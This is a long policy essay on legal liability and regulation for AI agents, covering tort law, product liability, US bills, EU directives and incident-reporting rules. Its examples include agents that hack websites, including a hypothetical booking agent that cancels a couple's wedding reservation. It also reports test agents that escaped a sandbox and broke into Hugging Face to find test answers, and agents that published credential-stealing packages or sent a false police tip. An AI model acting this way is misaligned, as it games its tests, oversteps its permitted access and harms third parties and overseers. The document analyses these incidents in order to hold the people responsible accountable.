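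Regulators' expectations can reach vendors in the same way. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, has published a framework for its examiners to evaluate how banks use AI and agents. It covers permitted uses, testing, vendor risk and independent challenge. The framework is not itself a law for banks, but a bank that expects examiners to ask about its agents has good reason to put the same requirements in its vendors' contracts.

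Insurers can set conditions for covering a company. An insurer might ask whether the warehouse's agents have only the access they need, and charge more or refuse cover if they do not. A company that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel International Control Services' cyber policy after an attack on the company. Travelers alleged that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

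Insurance conditions can be stricter than a safe harbour because the insurer has its own money at risk and may check the answers. But an insurer protects itself first, and if it cancelled the warehouse's policy because the agent had too much access, the hospital could win its negligence case against a warehouse that could not pay $5 million.

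## Who pays when an agent causes harm

Unlike the hospital, which knew which company had stored its medicine, a stranger harmed by an agent may not know whom to sue or on what grounds. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and removed another customer. That customer lost only a place in a class, but an agent could do the same thing to someone with much more at stake.

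Suppose a planner at an events company asks the company's AI agent to book a hall for 12 June, but a couple have already booked it that day for their wedding. The agent exploits a flaw in the hall's website to cancel the couple's booking and reserve the date, corrupting the hall's customer database in the process. The hall spends $60,000 restoring the database and loses $20,000 in bookings while its website is down. The couple get their hire fee back but lose $15,000 in deposits to caterers and musicians.

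The planner is the agent's user, and her employer is the deployer. A vendor sold her employer the agent, and a developer built the model inside it. The hall has no contract with any of them, so it needs a claim in tort or under a statute to recover its losses.

### The user and the deployer

The planner is easy to identify but hardly worth suing. To win a negligence claim against her, the hall would have to prove that a careful person would have given the agent different instructions or watched it more closely. The claim might succeed if she had told the agent to get the date "whatever it takes", or knew that it had broken into websites before. An ordinary booking request would probably not be enough, and she may not be able to pay $80,000.

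If she was careless, her employer would usually have to pay. Under a doctrine called respondeat superior, employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers themselves did nothing wrong. The hall would like to apply this doctrine to the AI agent too, but an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Legal agency begins when one person agrees to act for another, under that person's control, and software cannot agree to anything. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, which US courts often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it.

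Respondeat superior also depends on the employee having committed a wrong. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that courts generally cannot assess whether an act was legal unless the actor has some recognised legal status, which AI systems lack. It proposes giving AI agents legal duties, though not necessarily rights. A court could then find that the booking agent broke the law, but someone else would still have to pay because the agent has no money.

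A less drastic change would be to hold the deployer liable for the agent's actions as if the agent were its employee. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) considers it plausible that courts could extend this doctrine, respondeat superior, to AI agents acting for their designers or users. The hall would then need to prove only that the agent, in the course of the company's business, did something that would be wrongful if an employee did it. The events company might argue that hacking wasn't part of the agent's job, as employers often do when an employee commits a crime.

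Until courts take that step, the hall has to prove that the events company was itself careless, perhaps by giving a booking agent unrestricted web access and assigning nobody to monitor it. Even then, the rule against negligence claims for purely financial losses could defeat much of the claim. The hall's best argument is that corrupted data is damaged property, but American courts have disagreed on this. The couple's lost deposits are a purely financial loss, so the couple would probably recover nothing through a negligence claim.

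### What a company's system tells its customers

Customers are in a stronger position than strangers when a company's system misleads them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot said passengers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

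Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, about C$812, including interest and fees.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that relying on this information caused a loss. A customer wrongly promised £40 by the refund agent could make a similar argument, but the hall could not, because it did not rely on anything the booking agent told it. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

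In June 2026 a German court similarly held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users could check the answers themselves. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because companies would otherwise have a reason to replace human staff with software to avoid liability. The argument is persuasive, but both rulings concern statements, so a court could follow them without deciding who pays for a break-in.

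### The vendor as a legal agent

A company that sells software can be a legal agent, though the software itself cannot. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He says the software discriminates by race, age and disability. He sued Workday, although the employers were offering the jobs.

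US discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. The court dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

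Intent is also less of an obstacle for Mobley than for the victim of a hack. The court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed him to argue disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever its purpose. To succeed, he needs evidence that Workday's tools caused such a disparity.

This theory could matter a great deal for agents that screen tenants, borrowers or employees, if the relevant statute has similar wording. It does little to help the hall, which cannot cite a statute that makes the vendor liable as the events company's agent. The hall would have to sue the vendor for negligence or product liability.

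### Product liability and the developer

Under product liability, a company that sells a defective product can owe compensation to a stranger injured by it. US law often calls this strict liability because the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, though they must still prove a defect. If the alleged defect is in the design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm. The hall might show that the vendor could have blocked the agent from sending unusual commands to other companies' websites, which is close to the argument it would make in a negligence claim.

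A claimant also has to persuade the court that software is a product. Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, says courts are unsure whether AI models qualify. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* identifies a trend in claimants' favour, citing *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product-liability claim over a teenager's death to proceed against a chatbot's developer. The court distinguished defects in the app from the ideas expressed in its conversations. An agent that breaks into a database is easier to describe as a faulty product, since its maker could not easily defend the break-in as speech. But product liability, like negligence, rarely covers purely financial losses.

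The hall may be able to prove a defect without understanding the model. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Similarly, booking software does not normally break into websites unless something is wrong with it. But this inference would not show whether the fault was in the vendor's software or the developer's model.

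The developer is the hardest of the four to hold liable. It can argue that it supplied a general-purpose model, that the vendor chose the tools, and that the events company chose where to use them. The hall would need evidence about training and testing, most of which the developer holds. Yet Lior thinks the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. Only the developer can correct a dangerous tendency in the model for every customer at once. The gap Rossini finds for model developers is therefore serious.

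Contracts can widen this gap. The Future of Life Institute says developers routinely use them to shift responsibility onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model. A contract between the developer and vendor does not bind the hall, but it may stop the vendor from recovering from the developer what it pays the hall. If the vendor then goes bankrupt, its promise to bear the loss is worthless.

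Suppose the hall wins against three companies and a jury divides its $80,000 loss as follows:

Developer: 50%, or $40,000

Vendor: 30%, or $24,000

Events company: 20%, or $16,000

If the developer is abroad and will not pay, the amount the hall can recover depends on state law. Under joint and several liability, the hall could collect the whole $80,000 from the other two companies, which could then pursue the developer. Where each company owes only its own share, the hall would collect $40,000 and bear the rest of the loss itself. Recovering money from the developer is harder with open models because the developer may have no contract with the vendor and may not charge for the model.

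### Acts that would be crimes for a person

If the planner had broken into the hall's system herself, she could have gone to prison under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The hall could also have sued her under the act, since its losses exceed the $5,000 that such claims usually require. But the act requires intent, so the planner, the vendor and the developer are probably not liable for the agent's break-in. The planner intended only to book a hall, and the vendor and developer may not have known that the hall existed.

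The act also does not allow civil claims for the negligent design of software. Even if the hall proved that the developer had carelessly built a model that hacks websites, it would have no claim under the country's main hacking law. It would have to sue under state tort law, with its difficulties over data and financial loss.

Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that current law may hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. Weil is right about much of criminal law, because the agent performs the act and no person has the required intent. His warning is less convincing for civil law, where carelessness can be enough for liability. Even there, nobody may be liable if everyone took reasonable care, or if the hall cannot prove that someone did not.

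Weil's main remedy is strict liability for developing the most advanced AI models, whether or not the model is defective. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares advanced AI to dynamite and pet tigers. Strict liability already applies to blasting and keeping tigers because both activities are uncommon and remain very dangerous even with reasonable care.

Weil has also argued since 2024 for changes to punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, describes his proposal to let people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". He starts from the fact that no company can pay for a large enough catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of causing $100 billion of harm:

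Expected harm: $100 billion ÷ 10,000 = $10 million a year

Expected payment: $10 billion ÷ 10,000 = $1 million a year

The developer has no financial reason to care about the other $9 million. The same dangerous behaviour might also have a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a smaller accident, with damages the developer can afford. Adding $900 million in punitive damages for each such accident would make up the difference, because 1% of $900 million is $9 million. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which would make more money available and give insurers a reason to examine the risk.

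A court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true risk were 1 in 100,000, the right figure would be $90 million, and nobody has the data to tell which estimate is right. Strict liability for ordinary harms does not depend on this estimate, so it is the more practical of the two ideas. But the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that if courts regard AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Congress or the states would probably have to legislate.

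Harvard researchers Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain draw on medieval English law about animals to suggest a rule based on risk and ownership (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). Low-risk systems with clear owners are like Pomeranians, whose owners correct mistakes and compensate victims. Dangerous systems under human control are like pit bulls and need closer regulation. Low-risk systems without an owner are like foxes, and dangerous ones that nobody controls are like wolves.

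Comparing an agent to a dog is more practical than applying respondeat superior, because nobody has to pretend that a dog agreed to work for its owner or formed a criminal intention. But liability only helps when an agent has an owner to sue, as the booking agent does. An agent without an owner is like a wolf, and the law would have to prevent such agents from operating.

### Three bills in Congress

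Members of Congress have proposed different ways to close these gaps. All three proposals below predate December 2026, and any bill the current Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | Grounds for liability | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Hacking damage, combined with knowledge or a lack of reasonable safeguards | Senators Hawley and Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026 |
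| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm by their agents, even if they took reasonable care | Representative Trahan released a discussion draft on 7 October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Careless design, missing warnings, broken warranties or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Senator Durbin introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee |

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted AI firms to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy then announced a bill to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would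 face the same liabilities if they knew or should have known the agent could hack, but failed to add reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

The events company would probably escape liability under this bill, because it had no idea that its booking agent would break into anything. The developer would be more likely to be liable. Leading developers test their models' hacking skills, so they could hardly deny knowing about them, and the dispute would be over whether their safeguards were reasonable. Voluntary frameworks would then be evidence on that question, much as they are in negligence cases. The bill would not help the hospital or the refund customer, since neither was hacked.

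Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further with her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The hall could therefore skip the argument about safeguards, though it would still have to show that the developer's agent caused its loss. The Act is a discussion draft, open to comments before a formal bill, so its terms may change.

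The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley also supports, adapts product liability to AI. Bexis (2025), writing on a product-liability law blog, lists four grounds for a claim: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that a court could infer a design defect without proof of a specific defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not due solely to other causes. That would help the hall, which has no access to the model.

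According to the summary of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer could be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or outside the court's reach, and could then seek repayment from the developer. Foreign developers would need a US representative to receive legal papers. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, including terms between developers and deployers.

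A deployer would otherwise be liable under the bill only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If a solvent developer were in court, the judge would have to dismiss any deployer that had done neither. The events company could therefore get out of the federal case even if it had carelessly given its agent far too much access. The hall might still sue it under state law, which the bill would override only where the two conflict. But the bill addresses faulty products much better than it addresses the excessive permissions behind many of the incidents so far.

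### Existing law and the cost of strict liability

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. According to Stanciuc, Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". A company that expects to pay for accidents can choose the cheapest way to prevent them, without waiting for an agency to write a rule that may soon be outdated.

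Some lawyers who sue AI companies partly agree. Ryan Clarkson told Axios that consumer-protection and product-liability law can provide much of the accountability needed while governments debate new rules. At the Senate hearing, Paul Ohm praised the common law as flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. But he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call.

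Bessent argues that creators should be liable for what they build, but that requires laws that hold them liable, and in the hall's case current law may not. Lawsuits over the next few years could fill some gaps, for example by establishing that AI models are products. But judges cannot remove the hacking statute's intent requirement or its bar on claims for negligent software design. Anyone who, like Bessent, prefers liability to regulation therefore has good reason to support at least some legislation.

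Strict liability is more controversial. Economists usually defend it by arguing that even a careful company causes some accidents, and should count their cost when it decides whether to sell a product and how widely. Suppose a booking agent earns its developer $5 million a year and benefits customers by another $2 million, but causes $8 million of harm to outsiders even with due care. Society loses $1 million a year. Under negligence, the developer keeps selling the agent because it pays for none of that harm. Under strict liability, it would lose $3 million a year and stop selling it.

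The main objection is that strict liability can also drive out valuable products. If the same agent benefited customers by $50 million, society would gain

$5 million + $50 million − $8 million = $47 million

a year, but the developer would still lose $3 million under strict liability. It could solve the problem by raising its prices by at least $3 million in total, which customers gaining $50 million should be willing to pay. The objection is therefore weak for commercial agents and stronger for free open models, whose developers cannot recover the cost from the people who benefit.

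Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas objects that separate state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Liability* that a federal moratorium on state AI rules would replace emerging accountability with a regulatory vacuum. Frazier's concern about small developers is still reasonable. A flaw in one popular model could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day, so insurers could not spread the risk as they do with car accidents. Cover might therefore be expensive, but a developer's small size does not reduce its victims' losses.

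Strict liability for developers may also give victims and deployers less reason to take care. The hall might have fixed its website for $500, and the events company could have limited the agent to a list of approved booking sites at almost no cost. If the developer always paid the full bill, neither would have much reason to do so. Courts can keep victims careful by reducing damages when a victim was careless, but to keep deployers careful they need to make them pay a share. This is a good argument against rules that dismiss claims against deployers too easily.

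Liability is also slow, and few people will sue over a missed fitness class. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares liability with two alternatives. Governments could offer companies immunity in return for safeguards such as outside audits, or set up a fund that compensates victims without proof of fault. A fund would suit small losses like the £40 refund. But if every company paid the same contribution, a careless company would save nothing by improving, so the fund would need to charge more to companies with worse records. Immunity has the same danger as a weak safe harbour and would leave victims to bear losses that the safeguards did not prevent.

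### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has chosen a form of strict liability with important limits. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whereas American courts are still deciding case by case whether software is one.

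The manufacturer of a defective component is liable too, so an injured person may be able to sue both the vendor of an agent and the developer of its model. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to the victim. They also remain liable for defects that arise after the sale while the product is under their control, such as those caused by a bad update. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a vendor that builds such software into a paid product is liable for defects in that product.

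The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

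Ignoring the AI RMF would not trigger the presumption about safety requirements, because the framework is not mandatory. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Developers of new models are likely to use it often. It would be harder to use against a claim about agents that follow hidden instructions in emails, because researchers have documented that problem for years.

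The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses. Discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself to support a claim.

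If the events company, the hall and the couple were all in Europe, the hall could not claim under the directive, because it is a business and uses its database professionally. The couple could not use the directive to recover their $15,000 in deposits. If the agent had also deleted their engagement photographs from the hall's server, they could claim for those, because the photographs are personal and have no professional use. The refund customer and the accounts-payable company that lost $380,000 would also get nothing under the directive. Many of the harms that office agents are likely to cause therefore fall outside it.

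It also gives victims little recourse against a careless deployer. A company that buys an agent and gives it too much access does not count as the manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the product. Victims then have to rely on national fault-based law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove but withdrew it in 2025.

Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, have criticised gaps in the EU's rules or their enforcement since the agent incidents of 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act adequately addresses the risks from autonomous agents. But the Act's fines go to public authorities, so they would not pay to repair the hall's database. The Product Liability Directive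 may not help if an agent escapes during testing, because a manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service.

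## What regulators can require that guidance cannot

Lawsuits usually begin after someone has suffered a loss and worked out whom to blame, but a regulator can act earlier. If the law gives it the power, it can make a company report an incident, hand over records, let inspectors in, stop using a system or pay a penalty. The AI RMF recommends some of the same activities but leaves the company to decide whether and when to do them. The refund shop might keep a switch that stops its agent, but only a regulator or a court could order the shop to use it.

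In March 2023, for example, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month while it changed its privacy notices and controls.

Regulators can halt or punish only what they know about, so they first need the power to compel reports. A series of incidents in 2026 tested how much companies disclose without being compelled.

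### What companies disclosed in 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, apparently without being told to. The AI evaluator METR later found that about 700 agents took part, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

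KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

Other developers had similar incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes cases at OpenAI and Google, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two at Anthropic. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on liability for rogue agents, adds two earlier cases at OpenAI. *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (Brangham and Norris) reports that Meta has also had agents go rogue.

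| What the agents did | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI identified its agents five days later |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May | Outside researchers found both cases before OpenAI disclosed them |
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June | OpenAI waited a month, then emailed a general government inbox |
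| Google's Gemini hacked three companies | Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete US visa applications in May and August | Anthropic reported it to the government and disclosed it in October |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July | Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October |

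These incidents came from tests and training, not from customers' deployments. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the Hugging Face test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a shop's refund agent would misbehave, but better evidence of how disclosure works when companies control it. In three of the six rows, outsiders found the problem or asked about it before the developer told the public.

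The Philadelphia case also shows the limits of a reporting deadline. If the law had given Anthropic 15 days from discovery to report the false tip, Anthropic would probably have met the deadline, even though the police had received the tip more than two months earlier. A duty to report incidents therefore needs to come with a duty to look for them. Otherwise a company can delay its reports by monitoring its agents less closely.

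### Why state laws probably required no report

Three states have passed laws that make developers of the most advanced models report "critical safety incidents". California's SB 53 is in force, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three use essentially the same definition, which covers four kinds of incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or bodily injury
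- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last category could apply. Arnold and Llerena consider each of its conditions. The agents broke out of their environment, but it is unclear whether they deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to finish the task. The test was designed to elicit hacking skills, though not an attack on a real company. The increased risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to satisfy, since the break-in was far from causing mass injury. Arnold and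 Llerena conclude that the laws arguably did not require a report, and the MIT Technology Review article reaches a similar conclusion.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a reasonable aim, but the definition also excludes many early warnings. The company itself judges whether an incident reveals a greater risk of catastrophe and so must be reported, but officials might need the report to make that judgement.

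California's law gives developers 15 days to file a report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York and Illinois laws set a 72-hour deadline. These laws don't cover the shop or the accounts-payable company, because they apply to developers of frontier models and not to the businesses that deploy them.

SB 53 requires little detail in an incident report. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the developer has to give only the date of the incident, the reason it is reportable, whether the model was in internal use, and a "short and plain" description. The state cannot use the law to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The text of *SB 53* also exempts the reports from California's public-records law, so a victim could not request one.

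Eastgate Software's *U.S. AI Regulations in 2026* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million. Suppose a developer expects a candid report to cost it $5 million in lost sales and legal fees, and thinks the state would discover half of the incidents it concealed. Its expected fine for concealing one would be

50% × $1,000,000 = $500,000

The fine alone would not persuade this developer to report. It might still report because it would lose more customers over a cover-up than over the incident itself, but it would have that reason even without a law.

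LawAI proposes requiring developers to report any cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously and any case in which a model gets around their controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and keep the evidence for five years. The state could compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and publish its findings. California has already ordered officials to recommend a broader definition of a critical safety incident, so some of these proposals may be adopted.

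### Investigations with borrowed powers

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI invited researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Their work produced much of the public information about the incident, but Newsroom America reports that OpenAI limited their access and the length of their investigation, and kept the final say over what they published. Mission Local adds that they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. How managers responded to a warning is a central question in accountability.

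Officials have used other laws to ask such questions. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by the FTC, a Senate subcommittee and state attorneys general. Some states are acting together, while others, including California and Florida, have opened their own inquiries. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection law on 24 August, according to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Tech Policy Press).

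A court can enforce a subpoena, but not an invitation. However, legislators wrote consumer-protection laws for companies that cheat their customers, and Hugging Face was not a customer that OpenAI had cheated. The attorneys general may obtain the documents and still find that no consumer-protection law prohibits what happened.

Nguyen and colleagues also criticise the word "rogue". They argue that investigators who focus on a model's behaviour, rather than on its design and management's decisions, risk building the company's defence for it. The objection is fair, because establishing accountability requires investigators to ask who approved the test environment and who was supposed to be watching, as well as the technical question of why the agents left it.

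### The EU AI Act and model developers

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator many of the powers that American officials lack. It has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build from them. Duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

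Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude the break-in at Hugging Face.

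Serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches under both the Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed. Neither document is binding, but the underlying law is, and the Commission is its only enforcer, so a developer that ignores the Commission's interpretation takes a considerable risk.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta say the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, in which its agents flooded a software package registry with hundreds of their own packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian breach.

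The Act may also not apply to a model that a developer uses only internally. An unreleased model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural basis for a duty to report. If the next incident involves only unreleased models, the developer will have a better argument for not reporting it.

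### The AI Act and companies that deploy agents

The Act's rules for AI systems depend on what a system is for. The strictest apply to "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, access to public benefits and the operation of critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the vendor, must design a high-risk system to log events automatically and to let people understand, override and stop it. The provider must also report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days.

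The deployer has duties of its own. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. These duties resemble what the AI RMF recommends for monitoring, oversight and shutdown, but a company can be fined for skipping them.

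The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, these rules do not require a European company to keep a log for its recruitment agent.

Because the Act classifies systems by use and not by design, five agents built on the same model with similar software can fall into different categories:

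| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Issues refunds | No | Customer service is not a listed use |
| Pays suppliers | No | Bookkeeping is not a listed use |
| Books venues | No | Neither is event planning |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is listed |
| Scores people applying for loans | Yes | Credit scoring is listed |

The claim that most agents fall outside the AI Act is therefore too broad. Most probably fall outside its high-risk rules, because much office work involves moving information and money, and most of those tasks are not on the high-risk list. But nobody has a reliable count of agents by use, so "most" is a guess. Other rules can still apply to agents outside the high-risk category. For example, customers generally have to be told that a refund agent they are talking to is an AI, and the developer of its underlying model has the duties already described.

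An agent's use can also change much faster than an ordinary program's. Suppose a manager at the shop asks the refund agent to read 200 job applications and pick the best ten. Nobody has changed the agent's code, but it is now doing high-risk work. If the vendor did not intend the agent for recruitment, the shop has changed its purpose and can take on all of a provider's duties under the Act. That rule is sensible for a company that plans such a change, but a small shop might not notice it had made one. A technical limit on the agent's tasks would protect the shop better than a policy would.

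Classifying agents by use bases the rules on the risk to people's rights and safety, and it spares harmless agents unnecessary rules. But it misses the risk created by an agent's access. The accounts-payable agent lost $380,000 because it could both edit bank details and release payments, and neither permission would make it high-risk under the Act.

### Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses

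Some industries already have regulators that can demand information, whatever technology a company uses. Examiners can inspect a US bank's records, order it to stop an unsafe practice and impose fines. A bank must also tell its regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. This rule would probably apply if an agent shut down a bank's payment system for a day, but it would not cover one misdirected refund.

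Guidance for banks is less complete. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on managing model risk, reportedly excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank could therefore follow it for a credit-scoring formula but find nothing in it written for an agent that moves money. Examiners can still examine the agent, because they can ask about any unsafe practice. The OCC's framework for its examiners covers agents, which partly fills the gap for national banks.

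Rules on data breaches can work in the same way. Under US health-privacy law, the clinic whose scheduling agent sent 5,000 patients' files to a stranger would usually have to notify those patients and the government within 60 days. In the EU, a company normally has 72 hours to tell its data-protection authority about a breach that puts people at risk. The harm triggers these duties whether a person, a program or an agent caused it, so they applied to agents without amendment. They do not help someone whose loss involves no personal data, such as the supplier waiting for its $380,000.

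### Bills on consumer agents and model releases

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed rules for agents that consumers use for shopping and similar tasks. His office's summary of the draft bill, *AI AGENT Act*, says that an agent with access to someone's email, accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests before its own.

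Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it would require agents and, in effect, their providers to follow users' instructions, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, protect users' data and keep auditable records in real time. Users could not waive these protections. Providers would register with the FTC, which could remove a provider from the register and seek civil penalties, potentially for each affected user. In return, large online platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms.

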